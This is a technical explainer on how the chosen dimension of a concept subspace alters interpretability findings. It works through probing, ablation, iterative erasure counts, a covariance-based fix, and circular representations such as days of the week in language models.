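# How the Chosen Dimension of a Concept Subspace Changes Interpretability Conclusions

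## Directions, subspaces and the number that has to be chosen

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain what happens inside a trained neural network. Much of the work concerns concepts, which are properties of an input or output, such as whether a noun is plural, whether a statement is true, or whether a chatbot is about to refuse a request. Researchers look for a concept in the numbers the network computes on the way to its answer, and often locate it along a single direction in the space of those numbers or within a small set of directions. These directions span a concept subspace, and the number of independent directions is its dimension or rank, k. Researchers have to choose k before they read, delete or edit the concept. They often do so by default, and k is often one.

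### Activations and the linear representation hypothesis

Most current language models are transformers. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes how they process text. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A lookup table turns each token into a vector of d numbers, where d is often above a thousand. Each layer then updates that vector using information from other tokens, keeping its length at d. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token. The vector at one layer and one token position is called an activation, h.

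There is little reason to expect plurality to sit in a single entry of h, such as the 412th. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that multiplying word vectors by a random invertible matrix, then undoing the multiplication in the next set of weights, gives a model that behaves identically although every individual number has changed. Each old direction becomes a new one, so a direction could still represent plurality even if no single entry did.

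The linear representation hypothesis is the conjecture that networks represent concepts as directions. It grew out of a regularity in word vectors: the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", as if one arrow stood for gender. Elhage and colleagues gave the idea its usual modern form. If concepts 1, 2 and so on are present with strengths $x_1, x_2, \dots$, then the activation is a weighted sum of their directions,

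$$h = x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + \dots$$

Their main argument for expecting this is that a layer starts by applying a linear function, so a neuron in the next layer can detect a linearly stored concept in one step. They also showed in small artificial networks that a model can store more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them almost perpendicular directions, which causes some interference between concepts. They call this arrangement superposition.

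*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counts five papers that had used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" by 2022 and 612 by December 2025. The phrase's meaning has also broadened. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) distinguishes three senses: that all the difference vectors for a concept lie in one shared subspace, that a linear classifier can measure the concept, and that adding a vector can change it.

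Another ambiguity concerns rank. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah, a co-author of *Toy Models of Superposition*, conceded that the original definition of linear representation conflated the claim that concepts are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly, meaning that they add up and that scaling the vector scales the intensity. Olah considers the second claim much deeper. A concept could satisfy it and still occupy more than one dimension. Lee and colleagues argue that a statement about linear representation is testable only if it names the model, the layer, the concept and the data. A statement about a subspace also needs to specify its dimension, k.

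### Three ways to find a direction

The simplest method is the difference of means, $\mu^+ - \mu^-$, which subtracts the average activation on inputs that lack the concept from the average on inputs that have it. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, did this with plain true and false statements about cities, translations and the sizes of numbers. Subtracting one average from another gives a single vector, so the method returns one direction no matter how many the network uses, and its output is not evidence that the concept is one-dimensional.

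A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict the concept from h. The most common version, logistic regression, learns a weight vector w, which serves as the direction. For a concept with two values this again yields a single vector, though not necessarily the same one. Marks and Tegmark explain that if another property varies in the data along a direction that overlaps with the truth direction, training tilts w away from that property's direction to reduce the interference. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give an example with the concepts "cat" and "happy". If the network writes the two along directions that are not perpendicular, a probe that reads "cat" without error has to be perpendicular to the "happy" direction. The probe's vector therefore cannot coincide with the direction along which the network writes "cat", although both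 are good cat vectors.

Principal component analysis makes the choice of k visible. It finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on for as many directions as the user wants. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, applied it to word vectors with 300 entries. They computed the difference between the vectors in each of ten pairs, such as she/he, woman/man and Mary/John, and found that the first component of these differences accounted for most of the variance, far more than the top component of ten random vectors does. They used this component as the gender direction, but their algorithm lets the user set k to any whole number from one upwards.

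*Representation Engineering* (2023) applied the procedure to language model activations and kept only the first component as its "reading vector". Olah warns in Anthropic's update that even when the first few components look clean and the rest look like noise, the apparent noise may be essential to the geometry, because a network may need those extra dimensions to keep similar values apart.

### From one direction to k

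To work with several directions at once, make them perpendicular to one another, scale each to length one, and set them side by side as the columns of a matrix U with d rows and k columns. In symbols, $U^\top U = I$. The k numbers $U^\top h$ are the coordinates of the activation inside the subspace. Two formulas then do most of the work:

$$\text{projection: } UU^\top h \qquad\qquad \text{ablation: } h - UU^\top h$$

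The projection is the part of h that lies in the subspace, and ablation keeps everything else. When k = 1, there is one direction and the projection is $(u \cdot h)\,u$. Replacing U with another set of perpendicular unit vectors with the same span changes neither result, so both depend only on the subspace.

The two parts are perpendicular, so by Pythagoras their squared lengths add up to the squared length of h. If a researcher adds directions to the subspace while keeping the existing ones, ablation removes at least as much of h as before. At k = d it removes all of h, so a large enough k will make any concept disappear, along with all the others. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) uses the name "linear subspace hypothesis" for the claim, which it attributes to Bolukbasi and colleagues, that all information about a concept lies in a linear subspace. With no limit on k this is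 trivially true, because the whole space is a subspace, so the claim is informative only when k is small.

Whether two directions are perpendicular also depends on a choice. Park and colleagues show that stretching the activation space and compensating in the vectors for the output words can change the angles between concepts without changing any output probability, so training does not determine the angles. *LEACE* (2023), a method for removing a concept with the least average disturbance, generally uses a slanted projection for a related reason: the condition for success determines which directions must be removed, but not where the remaining points land.

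### What researchers do with a subspace

Reading means predicting the concept from the coordinates $U^\top h$, usually with a probe, and reporting the accuracy. High accuracy shows that these coordinates contain information about the concept. Lee and colleagues insist that whether later layers use this information is a separate question, which requires an intervention to answer.

Erasing a concept means editing h so that probes can no longer recover it, and ablation is the simplest such edit. This is usually guaranteed only for linear probes, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a nonlinear classifier may still find the concept.

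Swapping, or an interchange intervention, replaces the part of one activation that lies in the subspace with the same part of another: $h_b - UU^\top h_b + UU^\top h_s$, where b is the base input and s is the source. If the output changes to match the source, the subspace carries something the network uses. When k = d, the swap replaces the whole activation, which is called whole-state patching. Marks and Tegmark patched activations from a prompt saying that Toronto is in Canada into one saying that Chicago is in Canada, and measured how far the model's output moved towards "TRUE".

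Steering means changing a model's activations while it generates text, typically by adding a vector. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) describes the general case as adding k directions, each with its own strength, and notes that most existing methods assume k = 1. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) describe the same one-dimensional assumption behind steering and report that steering's success varies markedly from concept to concept.

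### An example in three dimensions

A hypothetical network handles English, French and German text, and its activations have only three numbers. The first two numbers encode the language, with English at (2, 0), French at (0, 2) and German at (−2, −2). The third number, which is unrelated to language, is +1 if the subject of the sentence is plural and −1 if it is singular, and the network uses it to make the verb agree. Later layers choose the output language from the second number alone, writing French if it exceeds 1, German if it is below −1, and English otherwise.

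A German sentence with a singular subject has the activation (−2, −2, −1), whose squared length is 4 + 4 + 1 = 9. We ablate one coordinate, then two, then three.

| k | Activation after ablation | Squared length left | Output language | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−2, −2, −1) | 9 | German | correct |
| 1 | (0, −2, −1) | 5 | German | correct |
| 2 | (0, 0, −1) | 1 | English | correct |
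| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | English | guesswork |

At k = 1, a researcher deletes what looked like the language direction, sees no change in the output, and may wrongly conclude that the network does not use its representation of language. The rank was too low to remove all of that representation. The second number still takes the values 0, 2 and −2 for the three languages, so a newly trained probe would identify all three, and the later layers use that number as before.

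At k = 3, removing the subspace erases the language but also breaks subject-verb agreement. The rank is too high, so the subspace includes a dimension that doesn't encode language, and removing that dimension causes the damage. Concluding from this damage that language and grammatical number are entangled would also be wrong, because they share no coordinate.

With three languages, k = 1 fails for any choice of direction, not just the first coordinate. The languages' positions form a triangle. Ablating one direction flattens this triangle onto a line, but its three corners cannot all land on the same point. One direction is enough to erase the difference between English and French alone. The direction from French to English is (1, −1, 0) divided by √2, and ablating it sends both languages to (1, 1), so they can no longer be told apart. German is perpendicular to that direction, so it stays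 at (−2, −2) and remains as readable as before. A researcher who tested only English and French would report that language has rank one and that the erasure was complete. The rank in this toy network depends on how many values of the concept the experiment includes.

In real networks, directions for different concepts overlap. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) states that if two unit directions have dot product ρ, ablating one leaves the other with squared length 1 − ρ², or 64 percent of the original when ρ = 0.6. For a larger subspace, the remaining squared length is $1 - \lVert U^\top u \rVert^2$, where the columns of U are an orthonormal basis for the ablated subspace and u is the other concept's unit direction. This quantity never increases as directions are added to U. An ablation can therefore leave part of the target concept in place while damaging another concept, and there may be no k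 that avoids both errors.

Anyone can check the conclusions about the toy network because its coordinates are fixed in advance. Language models come with no such list of coordinates, and a single successful experiment does little to supply one. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) makes this argument about a direction for the correctness of answers: steering along it can show that the direction matters, but not how many others do. A numerical rule for choosing k does not settle the number either. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) kept enough components to cover 98 percent of the squared singular values, a measure of total variation, and found ranks of roughly 70, but it acknowledges that this figure depends on the threshold and the estimator. Researchers have nevertheless drawn firm conclusions at one value of k about whether two concepts are entangled, whether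 a behaviour is steerable and whether a network needs a concept at all. The question is which of those conclusions still hold when k changes.

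## What the dimension of a concept can mean

An experiment can use the wrong k only if a right k exists. Researchers often use "dimension" for several different candidates for the right k, and these can differ for the same activations. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) reported in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* that a video model uses roughly 40 to 50 dimensions for a ball's direction of motion. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) responded in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* that the counting method behind this figure can give two different numbers for one concept, depending on the coordinates of the activations. Their proof needs only two coordinates and is mostly arithmetic.

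### Six quantities under one name

The generating dimension is the number of hidden variables in the rule that produces the label. The direction of a moving ball is a single angle θ, so its generating dimension is one.

The sufficient linear dimension is the smallest number of linear functions of h that preserve all the information in h about the label. This is the smallest r for which some matrix B with r columns makes the label Y independent of h given $B^\top h$. If a network stores an angle as the pair (sin θ, cos θ), the sufficient linear dimension is two, because neither number alone determines the angle. Statisticians call this quantity the structural dimension, and it can exceed the number of variables needed when nonlinear functions of h are allowed. *Transformed sufficient dimension reduction* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of an outcome equal to $X_1 + X_2^2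 + X_3^3 + \exp(X_4)$ plus noise. The sum is a single nonlinear function that is enough to predict the outcome, but doing so with linear functions takes four.

The feature-label cross-covariance matrix Σ holds the covariance of every entry of h with an indicator for every label. Its rank is the number of independent directions along which the class averages differ. For a concept with two values, the rank is at most one, and the direction is the difference of means. For three languages, it is at most two. Because the rank depends only on class averages, it can be zero even when h determines the label completely. For example, if h contains a standard normal variable S and the label records whether |S| exceeds 1, both classes average zero, so there is no difference of means.

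The guarding rank is the smallest rank of an edit that hides the concept, where an edit that replaces h with Th has the rank of I − T. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) counts a concept as hidden when no classifier of a chosen type does better than always guessing the most common label. *LEACE* instead requires that no linear probe achieve a lower average loss than is possible without using h, for any convex loss, such as the one used in logistic regression. Under this criterion, an edit succeeds exactly when T sends every column of Σ to zero. I − T then leaves those columns unchanged, so its rank is at least the rank of Σ. A projection that removes only the span of those columns achieves this minimum. The guarding rank therefore equals the cross-covariance rank for linear probes under the *LEACE* criterion.

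They can differ under the criterion of Ravfogel and colleagues. In the |S| > 1 example, logistic regression learns nothing, so by the *LEACE* criterion the concept is already hidden before any edit. Yet a linear classifier that predicts "yes" whenever S > 1 is right 84 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for always answering "no".

The iterative erasure count is the number of rounds in a procedure where a researcher trains a probe, ablates its direction, and trains a new probe on what is left, continuing until a probe fails. The cumulative edit rank is the rank of I − T, where T is the combined edit from all the rounds. The two are equal if each round removes one new direction, but a round can remove two if its probe has two outputs, such as sin θ and cos θ.

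The dimension of a concept can also mean two other quantities. The first, based on variance, is the number of principal components needed to cover a stated share of the variation. The second, based on causal effect, is the number of dimensions in the smallest subspace whose contents, when swapped between inputs, change the output as changing the concept should.

### One concept, two counts

Jin and colleagues' example starts with two independent standard normal variables, S and N. The label is the sign of S, and N is irrelevant to it. The activation is

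$$h = (S + aN,\; N),$$

where a is a fixed number. Changing a shears the space, sliding the first coordinate by a multiple of the second. Subtracting a times the second coordinate from the first undoes this, so no information is lost at any a.

At a = 0 the activation is (S, N). A least-squares probe for the label points along (1, 0). Ablating that direction leaves (0, N), which contains no information about S, so the procedure stops after one round.

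At a = 1 the activation is (S + N, N). The probe can recover S by subtracting the second number from the first, so its weights point along (1, −1). Ablating this direction keeps only the component along the perpendicular direction (1, 1)/√2, which is

$$\frac{(S+N) + N}{\sqrt2} = \frac{S + 2N}{\sqrt 2}.$$

S is still in there. The covariance of S with its own sign is √(2/π), about 0.80, so the covariance of the remaining component with the label is √(2/π)/√2. Its variance is (1 + 4)/2 = 5/2. The share of the label's variance that it explains is the squared covariance divided by that variance (the label's own variance is 1):

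$$R^2 = \frac{1/\pi}{5/2} = \frac{2}{5\pi} \approx 0.13.$$

Before the ablation the share was 2/π, or 0.64, so a fifth of it remains. A new probe that predicts the sign of S from this remainder is right about 65 percent of the time. The second round removes the (1, 1) direction, which was all that remained of the two-dimensional space.

| Quantity | a = 0 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Generating dimension | 1 | 1 |
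| Sufficient linear dimension | 1 | 1 |
| Cross-covariance rank | 1 | 1 |
| Guarding rank | 1 | 1 |
| Iterative erasure count | 1 | 2 |
| Cumulative edit rank | 1 | 2 |

The first four rows are easy to confirm at a = 1. One variable, S, generates the label, and one reading, the first coordinate minus the second, recovers S. The class averages differ only along (1, 0). Setting the first coordinate to zero leaves (0, N), so a single well-chosen ablation would have been enough to remove S.

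The procedure needs a second round because it ablates the wrong vector. The probe's weights are (1, −1), but S moves the activation along (1, 0), the same mismatch that Garg and colleagues described for "cat". *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that the two vectors also transform differently under a change of coordinates. When an invertible matrix A maps h to Ah, a direction v becomes Av, but a probe's weights w become $A^{-\top}w$. Ablating the difference of means would have finished in one round at every value of a. Similarly, *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one such projection on real word vectors hides gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of the iterative method. Ravfogel and colleagues, who introduced that method, had concluded from it that dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions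 span the gender subspace.

How much the extra round matters depends on the surviving share, which for general a is $(2/\pi)\,a^2 / (a^2 + (1+a^2)^2)$. In this example, the share peaks at about 0.13, when a = 1. Ridge regularisation, a penalty λ on large weights, shrinks it further by turning the probe's weights to (1 + λ, −a), closer to the difference of means. At a = 1 and λ = 10, the surviving share is about 0.004. The theorem still gives a count of two for every nonzero a and every finite λ, because its stopping rule requires a remainder of exactly zero. Jin and colleagues point out that a practical threshold could reasonably give a count of one.

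The cumulative edit rank can also exceed the sufficient linear dimension and guarding rank by a wider margin. With two concept variables, two nuisance variables and a two-output probe whose two directions are both removed in each round, the edit rank is two at a = 0 and four, the whole space, at any other a, while the other two measures stay at two. In another control, Jin and colleagues mixed eight independent variables, only two of which determined the target, and removed one direction per round. With rotated coordinates, the exact-zero count was two. With maps that stretched some directions at least three times as much as others, it was eight, the whole space, in all 50 trials at each of four strengths.

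### The procedure behind the video result

Joseph and colleagues studied V-JEPA 2, a video encoder whose activations have 1,024 dimensions in the version they examined most closely. They trained a linear probe to predict the sine and cosine of a ball's direction of motion, removed the directions of both weight vectors from the activations, and repeated this until the probe performed close to chance. They concluded that the model spreads direction over tens of dimensions rather than storing motion in a compact variable, as a physics engine would.

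Jin and colleagues ran the published procedure, with the same optimiser settings and stopping thresholds, on artificial data where the correct dimension is two. They drew random angles, set S = (sin θ, cos θ), and sheared S with two-dimensional noise. With 4,000 samples and a = 0, all 20 runs stopped after one round. With a between 0.5 and 2, all 20 runs at each setting continued to a second round. For a = 1, the algebra of the two-output example predicts an R² of 0.20 for the second probe, and the measured average was 0.195. For a = 0.25, it predicts about 0.05, which is below the procedure's cut-off of 0.1, and those runs stopped after one round.

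At a = 1 the runs lasted 5.75 rounds on average, and two were cut off at the limit of eight. Joseph and colleagues take twice the number of rounds as the dimension, which here would give more than eleven dimensions in a four-dimensional space. The count can exceed four because the published procedure does not require each new pair of directions to be perpendicular to the pairs already removed, so later rounds can overlap with earlier ones.

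The study gives different figures for the video model in different places. The main text reports 40 to 50 features for direction, rising to 80 near the output. An appendix table lists 136 dimensions for layer 8, but in a steering experiment at that layer the probes ran out after 25 rounds, which would make 50. The table lists 400 for the last four layers. The number chosen affects a second finding, that direction and physical plausibility (whether the events in a video are possible) occupy nearly orthogonal subspaces. The direction subspace contains 13 percent of the plausibility subspace at layer 8 and 39 percent at layer 20. Random subspaces with 136 and 400 of the 1,024 dimensions would contain the same shares, so the overlap is at chance level at both layers and triples because the number of dimensions does.

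Small samples can inflate the count even without a shear. Jin and colleagues generated activations with 1,024 independent coordinates, only the first of which determined the label, and ablated an estimated difference of means. They then scored new probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. A new probe still scored 0.88 when the direction was estimated from 100 examples, and 0.57 when it was estimated from 8,000. Ablating the true direction lowered the score to 0.50. A concept with a guarding rank of one can therefore take many rounds to remove because each estimated direction is slightly off.

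A weak first probe has the opposite effect. Alam (2026), in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, applied the counting method to physical plausibility in a smaller video model, VideoMAE-base. Alam counted two or three and offers this as a reason why steering with one vector works. Joseph and colleagues had counted about 20 for the same concept in V-JEPA 2. But Alam's first probe was only 70 percent accurate, against 85 to 95 percent in the V-JEPA 2 models, so it had much less accuracy to lose before reaching chance. The counts are therefore poor evidence that the two models organise the concept differently, though they may well do so.

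### Do the network's own coordinates settle the matter?

An invertible map preserves all the information in an activation, and a dimension that belongs to the concept rather than to our description of it should stay the same under such a map. Such a map can change the erasure count, which is an argument against treating the count as the concept's intrinsic dimension.

The example establishes the last of these, and the claim about information is hardly in dispute, since the next set of weights can undo the map. Cain (2026) tried this on a trained handwritten-digit classifier in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*. Every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine similarity between pairs of activations changed by 0.13 on average.

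The premise most open to question is that a concept's dimension should stay the same under any invertible linear map. In its favour, *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) proves that for a large family of models the learned representation is determined only up to such a map. Two equally good networks might then hold (S, N) and (S + N, N), and it would be odd to say that the concept has one dimension in the first and two in the second. A useful quantity can also meet this standard. *Efficient estimation in sufficient dimension reduction* (2013) restates a well-known statistical result that the smallest sufficient subspace transforms with the variables under any invertible linear change, so its dimension stays the same.

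One objection is that a network's later layers operate on activations in their original coordinates. Nobody shears the activations of a deployed model, so perhaps those coordinates are privileged and a count made in them is the real one.

The strength of this objection depends on where in the network the activation sits. It is weak just before a final softmax layer, which turns activations into output probabilities. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proves that, given enough variety in inputs and outputs, matching probabilities determine the representation only up to an invertible linear map. The objection is stronger in the middle of a transformer, because layers normalise an activation before they use it. A common version, RMSNorm, divides the activation by its root-mean-square size. A rotation doesn't change that size, and *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*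 (2026) shows how the surrounding weights can absorb the rotation. *ARO* (2026) adds that the same rotation must be applied to every matrix that reads from or writes to the shared activation. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) finds even less freedom when the normalisation's learned scale factors stay explicit, typically only to reorder coordinates and flip their signs.

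A shear changes lengths, so the weights around an ordinary normalisation layer cannot compensate for it. They can compensate for rotations, reorderings and sign flips, but these do not affect Euclidean erasure. Jin and colleagues confirmed this on real activations, getting the same results at every step under 20 random rotations. The objection therefore has some merit for the middle layers of a transformer, where the coordinate changes that preserve the architecture do not change the count.

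That makes the count a well-defined property of the network, but not the dimension of the concept. Suppose the network's own coordinates are (S + N, N) and nobody ever transforms them. The next layer can read S exactly with one weight vector, and one ablation can erase it, but the count is still two. The extra round arises because the network stores the concept mixed with a nuisance variable, and training doesn't guarantee that a network will avoid such mixing. So the example undermines the usual reading of the count even if one rejects the premise about invertible maps.

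Jin and colleagues' tests on untransformed activations support the same conclusion. They used V-JEPA 2 activations for photographs in which a hand either touches an object or does not. A new probe scored an AUROC of 0.83 after one round of ordinary ablation, but 0.59 after one round that took the covariance of the activations into account. The two ablations used the same network, images and coordinates, and differed only in how they defined perpendicular.

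The paper's criticism does not extend to evidence gathered in native coordinates, so long as researchers present it as evidence about those coordinates. In the video study, this covers the layer at which direction becomes readable, the units tuned to particular directions and arranged in a ring, and the steering results. Joseph and colleagues steered activations towards a target angle and checked the outcome with a probe trained on other videos. Without steering, that probe's reading was 83 degrees from the target on average. Steering with one to five probes left an error of more than 50 degrees, and with 20 probes the error fell to 12. These results are better evidence for a many-dimensional representation than the count is, since they involve an intervention and a held-out test, but they are not conclusive. The held-out probe was trained on 103 videos with 1,024 numbers each, and with so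 little data many different weight vectors fit equally well. Some of the 20 probes may have been necessary only to make two noisy probes agree.

### A metric that moves with the map

Ordinary ablation takes the probe's reading w · h and subtracts it along w itself. The repair that Jin and colleagues propose is to subtract it along a different vector, Gw:

$$h \;\mapsto\; h - \frac{w\cdot h}{w^\top G w}\, G w.$$

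G is a positive-definite matrix that serves as a metric, defining lengths and angles for probe weights. Setting G to the identity gives ordinary ablation. G must change with the coordinates, so if h becomes Ah, G must become $A G A^\top$.

The covariance matrix of the activations transforms in exactly this way, so it is a natural choice for G. At a = 1 it has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). With w = (1, −1), the product Gw is (1, 0), $w^\top G w$ is 1, and the probe's reading w · h is S. The edit gives

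$$(S+N,\,N) - S\,(1,\,0) = (N,\,N),$$

which contains no trace of S, and the procedure stops after one round. At a = 0 the same recipe gives (0, N), and shearing (0, N) with a = 1 gives (N, N), so the two results are the same activation in different coordinates. Jin and colleagues prove that this correspondence holds at every step, for any starting metric and any invertible map, as long as the probe and its regularisation penalty transform consistently too. The count and the cumulative edit rank then no longer depend on the coordinates.

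In the eight-variable control, the covariance metric gave a dimension of two in every trial. On the hand-contact activations, Jin and colleagues applied maps that stretched some directions ten times as much as others, then rescaled each coordinate to its usual spread. After ten rounds of ordinary ablation, a probe scored 0.60 on the original activations and 0.79 on the transformed ones. With the plain covariance metric, it scored 0.52 under every map. The guarantee can fail in practice, because researchers with many coordinates and few examples usually stabilise a covariance estimate by shrinking it towards the identity matrix, which generally breaks the rule for transforming G.

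The theorem also does not determine which metric to start with. A researcher who starts with the coordinates (S + N, N), chooses the ordinary Euclidean metric there and converts it correctly to other coordinate systems will get a count of two in all of them, even though one dimension is sufficient. Covariance gives a count of one in this example, but a different set of videos or sentences has a different covariance and possibly a different count. Other proposals depend on assumptions about the concepts themselves. For example, *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) defines an inner product under which the network's basic units of representation are all perpendicular to one another. Jin and colleagues ask researchers who publish an erasure count to state the metric, probe, regularisation, sample and stopping rule, since changing any of these can change the count. They do not claim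 that any metric is the semantically correct one.

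## Concepts that one direction cannot represent

Some concepts need more than one dimension under any metric. The days of the week are the standard example. In language models, the activations for the seven days tend to lie around a circle in calendar order, with Sunday next to Monday. A circle needs two dimensions, so any method that returns a single direction flattens it onto a line.

If the days of the week are numbered from Monday = 0, day j can be placed at an angle of 2πj/7 on a circle of radius one, with coordinates (cos 2πj/7, sin 2πj/7).

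| Day | Position on the circle | Projection onto a line tilted by 12.9° |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.97 |
| Tuesday | (0.62, 0.78) | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | (−0.22, 0.97) | 0.00 |
| Thursday | (−0.90, 0.43) | −0.78 |
| Friday | (−0.90, −0.43) | −0.97 |
| Saturday | (−0.22, −0.97) | −0.43 |
| Sunday | (0.62, −0.78) | 0.43 |

The first coordinate is the projection onto the horizontal axis, where Tuesday and Sunday both land on 0.62, Wednesday and Saturday on −0.22, and Thursday and Friday on −0.90. Tilting the line separates these pairs but puts the days out of order. At 12.9 degrees, the order from highest to lowest is Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday. Every other tilt has a similar problem, because the projection falls along one side of the circle and rises along the other, so days from the two sides interleave. The 12.9-degree tilt gives the largest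 possible gap between the closest pair of days, but that gap is only 0.19, compared with 0.87 between neighbours on the circle.

All seven values on the tilted line differ, so in principle one number still identifies the day, but a little noise would mix them up. Arithmetic is also harder, because "three days later" is a rotation by about 154 degrees from any starting day on the circle, while no single shift along the line works for every starting day.

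The apparent rank also depends on how much of the circle the data cover. Suppose a concept such as hue is spread evenly around a circle. The variance over the whole circle splits equally between two axes. If the data cover only a quarter of the circle, one axis holds 96 percent of the variance, so a researcher who keeps enough components to explain 95 percent would choose k = 1.

### At most m − 1 dimensions

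The number of values a concept takes puts a ceiling on one kind of rank. Let $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_m$ be the average activations for the m values. The difference between any two of them is

$$\mu_i - \mu_j = (\mu_i - \mu_m) - (\mu_j - \mu_m),$$

so the m − 1 vectors $\mu_1 - \mu_m, \dots, \mu_{m-1} - \mu_m$ span all the differences. Seven days therefore give at most six dimensions. The bound applies only to averages, which can be equal even when activations vary with the concept, as in the earlier |S| > 1 example.

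Class averages sometimes fill far fewer dimensions than the maximum, which is K − 1 for K classes. The theory of neural collapse, which concerns classifiers in the last phase of training, predicts that the averages spread out as far as possible and fill all K − 1 dimensions. Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Neural Collapse*, trained small networks to add numbers modulo 97, a task with 97 possible answers. The networks arranged the answers on a circle, using two dimensions instead of 96. Tan and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off in training. Using all K − 1 dimensions improves the prediction loss by an amount that stays bounded as K grows, whereas the circle reduces the penalty for large weights by an amount that grows in proportion to K. A researcher can therefore use K − 1 as the upper end of a rank sweep over class averages, but not as an estimate of the rank.

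### Subspaces in image classifiers

Researchers working on images had already questioned single directions. Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2022), in *Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)*, argued that a concept is an abstraction with varied instances, so it should be represented by a low-dimensional subspace. Their method writes each activation vector as a combination of a few others, groups the vectors that help to reconstruct one another, and uses principal component analysis to find a basis for each group. On basketball photographs, it found separate concepts for shirts, heads, the ball and the gym. Single principal components gave less coherent concepts, missed the ball and split the colourful shirts among several vectors.

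*Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (2023) reported that a few subspaces could account for as much of a classifier's prediction as many more single directions. Comparing the number of concepts favours subspaces, though, because each subspace counts as one concept but can contain several directions. A comparison at equal total rank would be more informative.

### Irreducible features

A plane might contain nothing more than two unrelated directions. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, proposed a definition to exclude that case. For them, a feature assigns k numbers to each input on which it is active. It is reducible if some rotation and shift of the coordinates splits those numbers into two groups, a and b, that meet either of two conditions:

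- a and b are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a) p(b). Latitude and longitude might be an example.
- The data are a mixture: on some fraction of inputs b is exactly zero, and the remaining inputs form a separate group. Dog breeds with one direction each would be an example.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift achieves either split. Real activations rarely meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how closely they do. Their separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b (how much knowing one tells you about the other) over all rotations. In two dimensions, they search for this minimum over 1,000 angles. A circle scores high because, at every angle, knowing one coordinate determines the other up to its sign. Their mixture index is the largest share of points that fits inside a narrow band around some line. A high separability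 index and a low mixture index suggest an irreducible feature.

The mixture condition suits a continuous circle better than it suits weekdays. If every day were an exact point, a line through Thursday and Friday would contain two-sevenths of the data, and the strict definition would classify the weekday circle as a mixture. The classification therefore depends partly on whether any data lies between the days.

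### Finding the circles and moving along them

Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for such features without choosing concepts in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Two dictionary vectors could span a circle's plane, but both would be active on most inputs, which the training penalty discourages. The autoencoder is more likely to learn many vectors around the circle, with neighbours pointing in similar directions. The researchers therefore grouped dictionary vectors by cosine similarity and scored each group with the two indices.

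Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the ones for years of the twentieth century, days and months ranked 15th, 9th and 28th. Combining the indices differently lowered months to 105th and barely changed the other two. The circles usually appeared in a group's second and third principal components, while the first component measured how strongly the feature was active.

Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use circles for arithmetic, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 and 10 correctly.

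They edited the activation at the word for the starting day or month. They located a circle with a probe trained on the top five principal components, moved the activation to the position of a different day or month on it, and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts. They compared this edit with swapping in all five components from another prompt, swapping in the entire activation, and replacing the entire activation with the average. They measured the model's logit (raw score) for the original answer minus its logit for the new answer, so a negative number means the edit succeeded. In early layers, the two-dimensional edit worked almost as well as swapping the entire activation and usually better than swapping the five components.

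The five-component swap left the rest of the activation unchanged, including any trace of the original day, whereas the circle edit removed those traces by averaging. The comparison therefore does not show that two dimensions carried more information than five. It also did not test a single direction or a random plane, so it does not measure how much the second dimension contributed.

A further experiment gives better evidence that the plane was not an artefact of fitting a probe. At layer 8 of Mistral, the autoencoder's plane scored −2.01 on weekdays and the probe's scored −2.58. When the researchers applied the same two planes at layer 6, the autoencoder's plane scored −2.32, but the probe's had no effect (0.03).

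### Two revisions in 2026

Engels and colleagues concluded that the circles are the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports a different mechanism in Llama-3.1-8B. To find the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 at around layer 18, then converts 14 to February in later layers. Copying the activations in the relevant subspace from the prompt "6+8=" into a month question often made the model answer February, and the reverse copy raised the probability of 14. At the final token, where this addition happens, probes found no clear circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25.

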